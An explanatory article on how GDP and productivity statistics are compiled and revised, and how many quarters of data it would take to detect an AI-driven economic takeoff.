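# How long an AI takeoff would take to show in GDP and productivity statistics

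## What do GDP and productivity figures measure, and what counts as an AI takeoff?

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of the final goods and services that a country produces in a given period. Productivity figures compare output with the labor and equipment used to produce it. In the United States, the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) compiles GDP every quarter, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) compiles productivity and most price indexes. Governments, central banks and forecasters use these figures to judge the state of the economy, and many now also check them for signs that artificial intelligence is changing it.

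The US national accounts began because officials in the early 1930s had only fragmentary and sometimes conflicting data on the Depression. The Commerce Department commissioned the economist Simon Kuznets to estimate national income (BEA 2022, *Introduction*). Monthly income figures followed in 1938 and showed that incomes had dropped 11 percent between August 1937 and March 1938, a fall that annual statistics could not track. An AI takeoff, meaning a period in which AI progress speeds up sharply, would also test how quickly the accounts reflect a sudden change. How soon it would appear in them depends first on what they count.

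### Final output and intermediate inputs

GDP counts only sales to final users, which avoids double counting. BEA (2019), in *Fundamental Concepts*, another chapter of the handbook, explains this with a car. The price of a new car already covers the tires, and the price of the tires already covers the rubber, so adding up the sales of the rubber maker, the tire maker and the car maker would count the rubber three times. BEA can get the same GDP total by adding up each firm's value added, which is its sales minus its intermediate inputs (the goods and services it bought from other firms and used up), or by adding up the incomes that production generates. In 2007 the gross output of all US industries, which includes the double counting, was $26.2 trillion, while GDP was $14.5 trillion.

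The same rule applies to AI. Suppose a data center company, which for simplicity buys nothing from other firms, charges an AI company $40 for computing. The AI company charges a law firm $100 for a service that drafts wills, and the law firm charges households $300 for the finished wills. Sales total $440, but value added is $40 plus $60 plus $200, or $300, which is what the households paid. BEA does not count the $100 for the AI service again because it is an intermediate input, already included in the price of the wills.

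Now suppose that households buy the AI service themselves for the same $100, while the lawyers go back to drafting by hand and still bill $300. Households spend $400, so GDP is $400. The extra $100 is genuine production, because the lawyers now do work that they used to buy. The AI company's sales, costs and product are unchanged, but GDP now counts its product as a final purchase by households instead of an input to legal services.

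An intermediate input can still raise GDP, but only through the business that buys it. If the law firm uses the AI service to produce twice as many wills, real output rises, and the statistics record the gain as legal services rather than AI. If the firm produces the same number of wills with fewer lawyers, its output per hour rises, but GDP gains little until the lawyers who left produce something elsewhere.

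Most AI production today is intermediate and so nets out of GDP, according to *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026). Korinek and McKelvey add that a substantial share of the AI that consumers use directly is free, so measures based on revenue omit it. Exports count as final even when the buyer is a business, and so do business purchases of lasting assets such as servers or software packages, which BEA classes as investment.

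### From spending to output per hour

GDP in current dollars can rise because the country produces more or because prices go up. Statisticians separate the two with a deflator, a price index used to convert spending in current dollars into real GDP. "Economic growth" in news reports nearly always means the percentage change in real GDP. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) treats an improvement in quality as an increase in quantity, so the deflator should fall when a product gets better at the same price, but quality improvements in AI are difficult to measure.

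American statisticians usually state quarterly growth as an annualized rate, which is the growth there would be over a year if that quarter's pace continued. For quarterly growth *g*, the annualized rate is (1 + *g*)⁴ − 1, so growth of 1 percent in a quarter becomes about 4.1 percent. Annualizing makes quarterly and yearly growth comparable, but it also magnifies one-time changes, so a jump of half a percent in a single quarter appears as growth of about 2 percent a year.

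Labor productivity is real output per hour worked. BLS calculates it for the business sector by dividing BEA's output estimate by hours. Any delay or error in BEA's estimate therefore also affects the productivity figure. The table shows an invented economy over two quarters.

| | First quarter | Second quarter | Change | Annualized rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending in current dollars | $1,000 billion | $1,015 billion | 1.5% | 6.1% |
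| Deflator | 100.0 | 100.5 | 0.5% | 2.0% |
| Real output, in first-quarter prices | $1,000 billion | $1,010 billion | 1.0% | 4.0% |
| Hours worked | 10 billion | 10.04 billion | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| Real output per hour | $100.00 | $100.59 | 0.6% | 2.4% |

Real output in the second quarter is $1,015 billion divided by 1.005. Dividing that by 10.04 billion hours gives output per hour. At annualized rates, spending rises 6.1 percent and labor productivity rises 2.4 percent, and the deflator accounts for a good part of the difference. If the statisticians had missed an improvement in quality and the correct price change was zero, labor productivity would have grown at an annualized 4.5 percent, nearly double the published rate.

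Labor productivity rises when people work in better ways or have more equipment. Economists use total factor productivity to try to isolate the first cause. Its growth is the output growth left after subtracting the growth of labor and capital, each weighted by its share of income. If capital in the invented economy grew by 0.9 percent and labor receives two thirds of income, total factor productivity grew that quarter by 1.0 − (⅔ × 0.4) − (⅓ × 0.9), or about 0.4 percent. Because it is a remainder, it includes any errors in the other terms. The difference between the two measures matters for AI because companies are buying so much equipment, and installing more servers can raise a country's output per hour with no gain in total factor productivity.

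### Two meanings of takeoff

"Takeoff" can refer to AI capabilities or to the whole economy, and people arguing about what GDP should show often misunderstand each other because they are using different meanings.

For capabilities, the central idea is a research acceleration, in which AI research speeds up because AI does more of it. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, describe the extreme case, in which AI compresses years of progress into months or less. As AI systems take over research tasks, they enlarge the effective research workforce, which then builds better systems that enlarge it further. This loop can run quickly when the improvements are in software, because a company can put a better system to work on research almost at once, while new chips and buildings take years.

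A research acceleration does not have to feed itself in this way. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reserve the term "self-sustaining acceleration" for progress in AI capabilities that speeds up with no growth in outside inputs such as human researchers and computing power for training. In their simplest model, progress feeds itself if a 1 percent rise in algorithmic efficiency increases the flow of further improvements by more than 1 percent. Algorithmic efficiency rises when developers need less computing power to reach a given level of capability. If the response is smaller, progress slows unless someone adds people or machines. Their rough calibration puts AI below the threshold so far. To reach it, a one-point gain on a standard index of capabilities would have to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They estimate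 that a one-point gain has raised productivity by about 9 percent since coding agents arrived, and they think this effect is growing.

In economic terms, a takeoff means that output starts to grow much faster. The economist William Nordhaus wrote in a 2021 paper of "some boundary, after which economic growth will rise rapidly". The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* starts from that paper. In the lab's version, capital, including AI, replaces human labor in production, so the supply of workers no longer limits growth, and further technical progress then raises the growth rate itself. Some AI researchers define takeoff numerically. For example, Paul Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff, which AI Impacts quotes, is based on how quickly world output doubles.

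### Why the economy need not follow at once

Kokotajlo points out in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* that faster growth is an effect of AI capabilities, so it comes some time after them. The length of the lag is uncertain, but there are several reasons to expect more than a few months.

The feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research can run without AI being used in the rest of the economy. Cunningham and colleagues separate narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output, and in their model only the narrow ones drive the loop. AI could become very good at optimizing code, where a computer can check the answer, while improving slowly at work that is harder to verify. They call this split a strong simplification, and skills may well spill over from one kind of work to the other. Even if they do, a company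 with such a system will probably use it internally first. Chan and colleagues note that the relevant systems are used inside AI companies before anyone outside has them, and Kokotajlo adds that rival powers might hoard their best technology and never sell it.

Once AI systems are on sale, how fast they raise output depends largely on the physical world. Chan and colleagues list scientific experiments, supply chains for specialized materials and compliance with regulation as things that could hold back even generally superhuman AI. The slowest steps in a production process, which economists call weak links, also limit its speed. A drug company with a thousand times more candidate molecules, for example, still has to run its trials. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) cites work by Jones and Tonetti in which automation brings explosive growth only after every weak link has been eliminated.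 Firms also have to adapt. Estevão writes in *AI Can Lift Global Growth* (2026) that earlier general-purpose technologies brought broad gains only after years of investment in skills, management and institutions. In Canadian HR Reporter's *How can AI truly boost productivity?*, Alexopoulos of the Bank of Canada says that AI use is still concentrated in a few sectors, so significant gains will probably take time to reach the overall figures even if some firms already benefit.

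AI's small initial share of the economy can also delay its appearance in GDP statistics. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* divides the economy into a part that AI drives and a part that it does not, with the AI part growing faster until it dominates. If the AI part starts at 0.1 percent of output and doubles every year, it adds about 0.1 percentage points to growth in the first year, 0.2 in the second, 0.4 in the third and 1.6 in the fifth. The contributions in the first three years would be easy to miss because the economy's growth normally varies by more than that. GDP figures would therefore show very little for several years and then a sudden break, even though the technology had progressed steadily.

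A long lag is not certain. Korinek and McKelvey argue that better computer chips and free internet services had a limited effect on the economy because they depended on human labor and attention, and that AI may not face the same limit if it can replace the labor. Growth in AI capacity could then, on their account, show up abruptly in the headline statistics.

GDP growth can also speed up when AI progress has not. Building data centers counts toward GDP as investment when it happens, even if the data centers never produce much. Estevão warns that GDP can therefore overstate AI's immediate contribution while understating the wider productivity gains. A jump in GDP is weak evidence about AI capabilities until economists know what caused it.

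### The six delays

Six things have to happen before a speed-up of AI research shows up unambiguously in official statistics. They partly overlap, since BEA keeps revising old quarters while new ones come in, so the total wait is shorter than the sum of the separate waits.

1. The change has to spread through the economy, as firms outside the AI industry adopt the new systems and reorganize their work around them.
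2. Statisticians have to record it, which they can do only where their surveys, price indexes and categories capture the gain.
3. BEA has to publish the figures, beginning with an advance estimate about a month after the quarter ends.
4. The faster growth has to survive revision, because BEA replaces its early estimates with fuller data over the following years.
5. Analysts have to tell it from noise, which takes several quarters or more because growth jumps around even when nothing fundamental has changed.
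6. Economists have to trace it to AI and rule out other causes, such as a recovery from recession or a construction boom.

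## How soon are the figures published, and how much are they revised?

BEA normally publishes its advance estimate of GDP soon after the quarter ends, when it has only part of the data. It projects the rest, then replaces those projections for years as surveys and tax returns come in. These revisions matter for AI because BEA initially has little data on software, research and many services.

### What BEA knows at each stage

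*Revisions to Gross Domestic Product, Gross Domestic Income, and Their Major Components* (Fixler, de Francisco and Schaaf, 2024) describes the release calendar and much of the data behind it.

| Estimate | When BEA publishes it | What goes into it |
|---|---|---|
| Advance | About one month after the quarter ends | Monthly data on retail sales, trade, inventories and construction, with projections for missing months and for many services |
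| Second | About two months after the quarter ends | The late monthly data and early results from the Quarterly Services Survey |
| Third | About three months after the quarter ends | Full results from the Quarterly Services Survey |
| Annual update | Each September | Annual business surveys, tax returns, research surveys and government budgets, used to revise about five years of figures |
| Comprehensive revision | About every five years | The five-yearly Economic Census, new definitions and new methods, applied further back in time |

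The services figures in the advance estimate are weak because the Quarterly Services Survey, a Census Bureau survey of service firms, arrives too late to be used. Until 2017 BEA could not use the survey before the third estimate, but it now receives a partial version in time for the second. Software investment figures depend on the same survey, so the one in the advance estimate is largely a projection.

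Software spending does not always follow its recent trend. In BEA's *Gross Domestic Product, 3rd Quarter 2025 (Initial Estimate) and Corporate Profits (Preliminary)* (2025), software investment contributed 0.58 percentage points to annualized GDP growth in the second quarter of 2025 and only 0.07 points in the third. Projecting the second-quarter contribution into the third would have overstated GDP growth by about half a point. This method would work badly in an AI takeoff because it assumes that the recent trend continues. But the survey would correct most of the error within a month or two.

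Research spending takes longer to measure because BEA incorporates the National Science Foundation's annual research surveys into GDP only in the annual update. Until then, it estimates the spending less directly. A sudden rise in research spending at AI companies could take a year or more to show up in full, even in current dollars.

The annual data can be old by the time BEA uses them. For the update of September 2026, according to BEA's *Preview of the 2026 Annual Update of the National Economic Accounts* (2026), the newest annual business survey and the newest business tax returns were both for 2023. The Census Bureau had merged several surveys into one, and the detail that BEA needed was not ready for the 2025 update. Preliminary tax data for 2024 were not available either. (The update also introduced some new price indexes, including one for consumer software.)

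The growth figures for 2025 and 2026, when companies were spending heavily on AI, are therefore still based on monthly and quarterly indicators. If the lag stays the same, data from 2026 tax returns will be added to the GDP estimates in September 2029, or a year earlier if preliminary returns become available again.

BEA generally does not revise a year's figures between the third annual update and the next comprehensive revision. The last comprehensive revision was in 2023, so the next should come around 2028. It may change the definition of output as well as the estimates of it.

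### How large the revisions usually are

BEA revises a quarter's annualized real growth by an average of 0.6 percentage points, up or down, between the advance and third estimates, and by 1.2 points between the advance and latest estimates, according to its *Comparisons of Revisions to Real GDP* (2023). Fixler and colleagues get 0.58 and 1.21 for 1999 to 2022. The upward and downward revisions cancel almost exactly, so the advance estimate is not biased. If AI added one point to growth, the effect would be smaller than the 1.2-point average revision.

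Those years include the pandemic, which made the estimates more volatile. But the pandemic explains little of the average revision, because revisions in 1983–2002 were about the same size.

Waiting for the third estimate helps surprisingly little. Its average distance from the latest figure is 1.19 points, against 1.21 for the advance estimate. Most of the improvement comes from the annual updates, and the pattern is clearest in current dollars:

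| Estimate of current-dollar growth | Time since the quarter ended | Average distance from the latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Advance | 1 month | 1.29 points |
| Third | 3 months | 1.26 points |
| After one annual update | 9 to 18 months | 1.03 points |
| After two annual updates | 21 to 30 months | 0.72 points |
| After three annual updates | 33 to 42 months | 0.64 points |

The times assume that BEA publishes its annual update in September, as it does now. In most of the years studied, it published the update in July. On these averages, BEA takes about three years to halve the gap between its first figure and its latest one. Some of the remaining gap comes from changes of definition in the comprehensive revisions, and more early data would not remove that part.

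In the same study, revisions from BEA's second estimate of growth to the latest figure averaged −0.08 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 1.50. The second estimate for the third quarter of 2026 was 4.3 percent. If its revision comes from a normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation, the eventual figure has a 90 percent chance of falling within 4.3 − 0.08 ± (1.645 × 1.50), or between about 1.8 and 6.7 percent. That range runs from ordinary to extraordinary growth for the US economy. It is probably somewhat too wide for a normal quarter, because the pandemic inflated the standard deviation.

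BEA considers its early estimates reliable, with good reason for most purposes. They get the direction of change right 95 percent of the time and correctly place growth above, near or below its trend about 78 percent of the time. The second figure is the relevant one for spotting a takeoff, and it means the estimates misplace growth relative to its trend in more than one quarter out of five.

The parts of GDP that contain AI investment have much larger revisions. Fixler and colleagues find that real growth in equipment and intellectual property, the category that includes servers, software and research, changes by an average of 4.7 percentage points between the advance estimate and the latest one. The average is 8.3 points for business structures, such as data centers and factories, but only 1.0 for consumer services. Large revisions are expected because investment is volatile, but they make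 it risky to read much into one quarter of AI-related spending.

Getting source data sooner reduces the early revisions. In 2015 and 2016, BEA began to receive preliminary monthly figures on trade and inventories in time for the advance estimate. The average revision to export growth between the advance and second estimates fell from 1.69 percentage points in 2010–2014 to 0.42 in 2015–2019. The annual surveys have not been sped up in a similar way.

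### What happened to the figures for 2025 and 2026

The recent record has some revisions that were larger than usual. The table gives annualized real growth in percent.

| Quarter | Advance | Second | Third | After the September 2026 annual update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
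| Third quarter of 2026 | 3.4 | 4.3 | Not yet published | Not covered |

BEA halved its estimate of GDP growth in the fourth quarter of 2025 within three weeks. In *GDP (Second Estimate), 4th Quarter and Year 2025* (2026), BEA attributed the cut to downward revisions to exports, consumer spending, government spending and investment. New results from the Quarterly Services Survey lowered the estimates for health care and software. Updated trade data lowered the estimate of what foreigners had paid to use American intellectual property, and new construction data lowered the estimates of spending on factories and on state and local government building. BEA then cut its growth estimate to 0.5 percent in *GDP (Third Estimate), Industries, Corporate Profits, State GDP, and State Personal Income* (2026), mainly because of revisions to wholesale inventories.

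The annual update then covered every quarter from the start of 2021 to the first quarter of 2026. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, charts the results. The update lowered growth for the fourth quarter of 2025 again, to 0.2 percent. It also changed BEA's figure for the first quarter of 2025, after 18 months, from a fall of 0.6 percent to a rise of 0.1 percent.

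A revision can raise GDP growth while lowering growth in underlying demand, as happened with the figures for the first quarter of 2026. BEA's third estimate, released in June 2026, raised GDP growth from 1.6 to 2.1 percent, largely because the annual update of the trade accounts had lowered imports, which BEA subtracts when it calculates GDP. The services survey led to a lower estimate of spending on investment advice, and growth in private domestic demand (consumer spending plus private fixed investment) was revised down from 2.4 to 1.7 percent.

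The advance and second estimates both put growth in the second quarter of 2026 at 1.5 percent, but only because revisions to the components offset each other. BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026) shows upward revisions to spending on hospitals and doctors, again from the services survey, and to imports. On September 30 BEA raised growth to 2.2 percent, with upward revisions to investment, consumer spending and government spending. BEA released the regular third estimate and the annual update together that day, so the change combines new data for the quarter with new data and methods for earlier years.

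BEA raised its estimate of GDP growth in the third quarter of 2026 from 3.4 percent to 4.3 percent in less than four weeks. The first figure appeared in *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) on October 29, and the second in *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) on November 25. BEA raised the estimate because it had found more investment and consumer spending. Brown links the stronger business investment to the AI buildout and to software.

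A lower estimate of inflation accounted for 0.3 points of that upgrade. The estimate of current-dollar GDP growth rose by 0.6 points, from 5.6 to 6.2 percent, while the estimate of real growth rose by 0.9. A revision of 0.9 points is not very unusual. The average change between the advance and second estimates is 0.5 points, with a standard deviation of 0.4, so this one was one standard deviation above average.

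Another check is gross domestic income (GDI), the version of GDP that BEA builds up from incomes. It uses different data from the spending-based GDP figure, and the two often differ. In the third estimates for the fourth quarter of 2025, real GDI grew by 2.6 percent and real GDP by 0.5 percent. For the third quarter of 2026 they nearly match, at 4.4 and 4.3 percent, which is some evidence that growth really was strong that quarter.

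Income figures come out later than GDP, though, and BEA revises them more. In Fixler and colleagues' data, GDP changes by 1.26 points from the third estimate to the latest, income by 1.91, and the average of the two by 1.41. These figures do not quite support their recommendation to use the average, which they call more reliable than either measure.

### The 2025 shutdown

The federal government shut down from October 1 to November 12, 2025. BEA had planned to publish the advance estimate for the third quarter on October 30, but Bloomberg's *US Economy Grows at Fastest Pace in Years With 4.3% GDP Gain* (2025) reports that BEA canceled the release. On December 23 it issued a single "initial" estimate of 4.3 percent in place of the advance and second estimates. The first official figure therefore came 84 days after the quarter ended instead of 30. In January BEA revised the estimate to 4.4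 percent.

The backlog also delayed the estimates for the fourth quarter of 2025. BEA published the advance estimate on February 20, 2026, and the second and third estimates each came about two weeks late. The release calendar was back to normal by the end of April. A shutdown can happen in any year, and AI is moving fast enough that it could change a good deal during such a delay.

The shutdown also affected growth itself. The government provided fewer services while federal employees were furloughed, which BEA estimates took about 1.0 percentage point off annualized growth in the fourth quarter. Because the employees later received back pay, the government had paid the same amount for less work, and BEA recorded this as a temporary rise in the price of federal labor. Their return to work added to growth in the first quarter of 2026. Reuters warned in *US fourth-quarter GDP growth revised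 lower to a 0.5% rate* (2026) that neither the third nor the fourth quarter of 2025 gave a true picture of the economy.

One loss is permanent. BLS could not collect consumer prices in October 2025, and BEA needs those prices to deflate consumer spending. It filled the gap with the geometric mean of the seasonally adjusted September and November indexes:

October index = √(September index × November index)

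If the index was 100 in September and 101 in November, the formula gives 100.5 for October. This is a reasonable guess, but it spreads the two-month change evenly, regardless of when prices actually changed. If the true October price level were 0.3 percent higher than the guess, the quarter's average price level would be 0.1 percent too low, and annualized real growth in the spending that BEA deflates with the index would be about 0.4 points too high. The following quarter would have the opposite error. Later updates can improve many parts of the 2025 figures, but nobody can now collect October's prices.

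### When the productivity figures arrive

BLS publishes its first estimate of quarterly labor productivity five or six weeks after the quarter ends, once it has BEA's advance estimate of GDP. It publishes a revised figure about a month later, after BEA's second estimate.

For the third quarter of 2026, productivity growth was revised more than GDP growth. BLS first reported productivity growth of 3.6 percent, then raised it to 4.9 percent on December 8. Reuters' *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher* (2026) attributes the change to the GDP upgrade. GDP growth was revised up by only 0.9 points, but the productivity figure covers nonfarm businesses, which produce about three quarters of GDP. If the whole GDP revision came from those businesses, their output growth would rise by about 1.2 points, which accounts for nearly all of the 1.3-point productivity revision. Productivity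 grew more slowly over the full year, by 2.4 percent.

Hours worked, the other half of the productivity calculation, are revised separately. BLS estimates the number of jobs each month from a survey of employers. Once a year it replaces the survey's count for March with a nearly complete one from unemployment insurance tax records. It announces a preliminary correction in late summer and applies the final one early the next year. In September 2025 BLS announced a preliminary correction of minus 911,000 jobs, or 0.6 percent, for March 2025. If the estimates of output and average hours per job don't change, a correction of that size alone adds about 0.6 points to measured productivity growth over the year to March.

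Total factor productivity figures come out even later. BLS calculates them once a year and normally publishes the figure for the whole private business sector the following spring. A detailed breakdown by industry, which economists would want to trace faster growth to AI, takes longer. The joint BEA and BLS industry accounts with data through 2024 came out on April 27, 2026, nearly 16 months after 2024 ended. On the same schedule, the accounts for 2026 would appear in the spring of 2028.

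### Other countries

Other statistical offices balance speed and completeness differently. China's National Bureau of Statistics publishes quarterly GDP two to three weeks after the quarter ends. Eurostat publishes a first figure for the euro area after about 30 days, much like BEA, and adds detail over the following weeks. The UK's Office for National Statistics publishes its first quarterly figure after about six weeks, though it also publishes monthly GDP.

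Statistics offices outside the United States also make large revisions. In 2023 the British office announced that output at the end of 2021 had been 0.6 percent above its pre-pandemic level, not 1.2 percent below it as previously estimated. In 2024 China raised its estimate of 2023 GDP by 2.7 percent after an economic census. An analyst who wanted to confirm an American acceleration with foreign data would also have to wait for better sources, though the release schedules differ.

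### What nowcasts add

A nowcast is a model's estimate of GDP growth in a current or recent quarter, made before the official figure is published. The best known in the United States is the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's GDPNow, which is updated as monthly data on jobs, spending, trade and production come out. On November 25, 2026, about two months before BEA's advance estimate was due, GDPNow put fourth-quarter growth at 2.9 percent. *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”* (Chinn, 2026) compares this with 4.3 percent for the previous quarter.

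A nowcast's two-month lead is useful, but it mostly shortens the wait for publication. GDPNow forecasts BEA's first estimate, so a perfect nowcast for the fourth quarter of 2025 would have been 1.4 percent. BEA has since revised that figure to 0.2 percent. Nowcasters cannot use the services survey or the tax returns before BEA has them. They also rely on past relationships between monthly indicators and GDP, which might not hold during a takeoff. If output began to grow quickly while employment stayed flat, a model that relies heavily on job counts would probably underestimate growth.

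Even with good monthly data, economists can misjudge GDP growth by a wide margin. When BEA published its figure for the third quarter of 2025, nearly three months after the quarter ended, economists in a Reuters poll expected 3.3 percent growth, as RTÉ reported. BEA's figure was 4.3 percent.

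## How many quarters of fast growth does it take to tell a new trend from noise?

The latest BLS figure for productivity growth, 4.9 percent in the third quarter of 2026, is more than twice the postwar average. Quarters that far from the average are common. *Tracking Productivity in Real Time* (Kahn and Rich, 2006) found that since 1947, annualized growth had been either above 5 percent or below zero in 43 percent of quarters, while averaging 2.3 percent overall.

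The standard deviation, which is roughly how far a typical quarter lies from the average, was nearly 4 percentage points, but a few extreme quarters inflate that number. If growth followed a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a standard deviation of 4, about 53 percent of quarters would be above 5 percent or below zero. A standard deviation of about 3.2 would match the 43 percent that Kahn and Rich counted. Productivity growth has also been steadier since the mid-1980s, so 3 points is a reasonable value for an ordinary quarter before the pandemic. With that value, chance alone would produce growth of 4.9 percent or more in about one quarter out of five.

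### The wait for a lasting rise

Suppose an analyst knows the trend of productivity growth, and the trend then rises by *d* percentage points and stays there. The analyst averages the growth rates of the next *n* quarters to reduce the noise. If quarterly growth rates are independent and each has a standard deviation of *s*, the average has a standard deviation of *s*/√*n*.

To keep the risk of a false alarm at 5 percent, the analyst should announce a new trend only when the average is more than 1.645 × *s*/√*n* above the old one. But the analyst also wants a good chance of noticing a real rise, say 80 percent. After a rise of *d*, the average has an 80 percent chance of landing above *d* − 0.84 × *s*/√*n*, so that point has to coincide with the alarm level:

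*d* − 0.84 × *s*/√*n* = 1.645 × *s*/√*n*

Solving for *n* gives the number of quarters:

*n* = ((1.645 + 0.84) × *s* / *d*)²

| Lasting rise in annual growth | Quarters needed if *s* = 3 | Quarters needed if *s* = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 56 (14 years) | 99 (25 years) |
| 1.5 points | 25 (6 years) | 44 (11 years) |
| 3 points | 6 | 11 |
| 5 points | 2 | 4 |
| 10 points | 1 | 1 |

The time needed to detect a rise in growth varies with the inverse square of its size, so a rise half as large takes four times as long to detect. The economist Chad Syverson, writing for the Economic Innovation Group in *Understanding AI and Productivity* (2026), puts the gain from earlier general-purpose technologies at 1 to 1.5 points a year for a decade or two. If AI only matched them, detecting the rise would take 6 to 14 years of quarterly productivity data, and much of the boom could be over by then.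 Syverson finds that productivity has grown about 2.2 percent a year since mid-2022, against 1.5 percent in the 2010s. That rise of 0.7 points would take 28 years to detect in this way, while a rise of 10 points would stand out almost immediately.

### What the formula leaves out

Economists have to estimate the old trend from the same noisy data, which lengthens the wait. If they use the 60 quarters from 2005 to 2019, a 3-point rise takes seven quarters to detect, compared with six if the old trend were known. A 1-point rise takes about 750 instead of 56, because the error in the estimated trend uses up nearly all the error the test allows. Doubling the baseline to 120 quarters would cut the 750 to about 104. But that requires a constant trend over all 30 years, and productivity grew about twice as fast in 1995–2004 as in the 2010s.

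The formula also applies to a single test, run on a date the analyst chose in advance. People watching for a takeoff will check every new quarter. If each check has a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten years is 87 percent. To cut that ten-year risk to 5 percent, they need a threshold of about 3 standard deviations, and then even a 10-point rise takes two quarters to confirm.

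Correlation between quarters can lengthen or shorten the wait. Productivity usually falls in a recession and rises sharply when the recovery starts, so fast quarters tend to come in runs that look like a new trend. If each quarter's growth has a correlation of 0.2 with the one before, the wait to detect a 1-point rise grows from 56 quarters to about 83. Measurement error often pushes the correlation in the negative direction. If BEA overstates the level of output in one quarter and gets the next one right, growth looks too high and then too low, and the two errors cancel in the average. A correlation of −0.2 would shorten the wait to about 37 quarters.

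Data revisions lengthen the time needed to tell a new trend from noise, because an annual update can shift several years of growth in the same direction. Averaging more quarters does not remove this error.

A takeoff might also build up gradually, as in the first section's example of an AI sector that starts small and doubles every year. If *s* is 3, the average of four quarters has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, so it has to be about 2.5 points above trend for the test to detect a change. The AI contribution doesn't reach about 3 points until the sixth year, when the test has roughly a two-in-three chance of detecting it. Detection is almost certain a year later.

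### How economists date a change of trend

A structural break is a lasting change in the average growth of a series, or in some other feature of its behavior. An analyst can test for one by comparing growth before and after a chosen date, such as the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, but an analyst who chooses the date after looking at the data will nearly always find an apparent break. *The New Econometrics of Structural Change* (Hansen 2001) reviews the methods developed to deal with this problem, using productivity in American durable-goods manufacturing as its example.

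The analyst calculates the test statistic for a break at every plausible date and keeps the largest. The largest of many statistics will be high even when nothing has changed, so the threshold for significance is higher, at about three standard errors instead of two in the simplest case. The estimated break date is the one that makes the model fit best, and Hansen's program also reports a confidence interval for it. Hansen also discusses whether every shock moves a series permanently or the series returns to a trend that changes only occasionally. If every shock is permanent, a burst of growth may be just another shock rather than a sign of a new trend.

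These tests are better at detecting older breaks than recent ones. To have enough data to estimate growth on both sides of a break, economists commonly don't test for breaks in the first and last 15 percent of the sample. In quarterly data from 1947 to 2026, that means they can't find a break in the last 12 years or so. They can exclude less, but then they have only a few quarters on one side. Break tests are also poor at detecting the slow, continuous drift in productivity that a gradually spreading technology would cause.

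Kahn and Rich's model was designed for use in real time. They assume that the economy alternates between a high-growth and a low-growth regime, and they estimate the probability that it is in each one. In their technical paper, Kahn and Rich conclude that productivity data alone are not enough to identify these changes. They therefore add real hourly pay and real consumption per hour worked, which should share productivity's long-run trend, as well as hours worked, which help to identify the business cycle. Each series has three parts:

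*Q* = γ*X* + λ*x* + *z*

Here *X* is the common trend, *x* is the business cycle, and *z* is noise specific to that series. The multipliers γ and λ measure how strongly the series follows the trend and the cycle. A gain that appears in output per hour, pay and consumption together is more likely to be a change in *X* than one that appears in output alone.

*Is High Productivity Growth Returning?* (2025), a Cleveland Fed study that updates the model, estimates trend growth of 3.0 percent in the high regime and 1.3 percent in the low one. By the simple formula, that 1.7-point gap would take about 19 quarters to detect. The model would have recognized the changes of 1997 and 2005 within about two years, so the extra series help a good deal. (An early draft by Kahn and Rich put the lag for the 1990s at a single quarter.)

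The model has also been wrong. In mid-2005, weak growth in pay raised its estimated probability of a return to low growth. That probability fell after BLS revised pay upward, and in November 2006 Kahn and Rich reported that the underlying trend was still strong. With hindsight, the Cleveland study dates the start of a long slowdown to about 2005, so the mid-2005 warning was correct even though it came from less accurate data.

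Something similar may have happened in the other direction in late 2024. According to the Cleveland Fed, new and revised data raised the estimated probability of high growth from below 5 percent to 41 percent. BEA's revisions had added only 0.21 points a year to productivity growth since 2019, but 0.28 points to consumption growth and 0.35 to pay growth. The St. Louis Fed's *How Should the Promise of Higher Productivity Growth Change the Reality of ...* reports that staff using the same method put the probability at only 25 percent by the first quarter of 2026. *The Highs and Lows of Productivity Growth*, which uses the San Francisco Fed's own switching model, puts the probability of a low-growth regime at only about 75 percent for the end of 2019, after well over a decade of slow growth.

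A more basic problem is that Kahn and Rich's model assumes pay and productivity grow together in the long run, which would not hold if AI replaced workers on a large scale. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme scenario in which GDP growth reaches 15 percent a year by 2030 while labor's share of income falls from 60 to 45 percent. Hourly pay would then grow about 7 points a year more slowly than output per hour. This relatively weak pay growth could lower the model's estimated probability of a new trend. The model also has no regime for 15 percent growth, so at most it could assign a high probability to growth like that of the late 1990s.

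### The false signal of 2020

Real GDP fell at an annualized rate of about 28 percent in the second quarter of 2020, as businesses closed, and rose at about 35 percent in the third, as they reopened. Output was still lower than at the end of 2019, but anyone who saw only the third-quarter growth rate might have thought that explosive growth had begun.

Productivity was also misleading, because the people who lost their jobs worked disproportionately in restaurants, hotels and shops, where output per hour is low. If one worker produces $100 an hour and another produces $20, the average is $60. It rises to $100 when the second worker loses the job, even though the first produces no more than before. Measured productivity rose and later fell back. Syverson thinks the episode was probably "mostly a spurious measurement phenomenon", caused by changes in who was working and how fully firms used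 their capacity.

A single extreme quarter can cause a false alarm even when growth is averaged over two years. One quarter of 35 percent growth followed by seven quarters of 2 percent averages about 6 percent. With *s* at 3 and an old trend of 2 percent, the alarm level for eight quarters is 3.7 percent, so the analyst would announce a new trend. The switching model also showed some sign of a shift to high growth in the 2021 data, though this had faded by 2022.

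The Cleveland study dealt with the pandemic by estimating its model only on data up to 2019, which seems sensible because the reason 2020 was unusual is well known. But an explosive takeoff would also begin with an extreme quarter, and analysts might at first be tempted to discard that too. Without an independent explanation of the jump, they would have to wait to see whether the next quarter reversed it.

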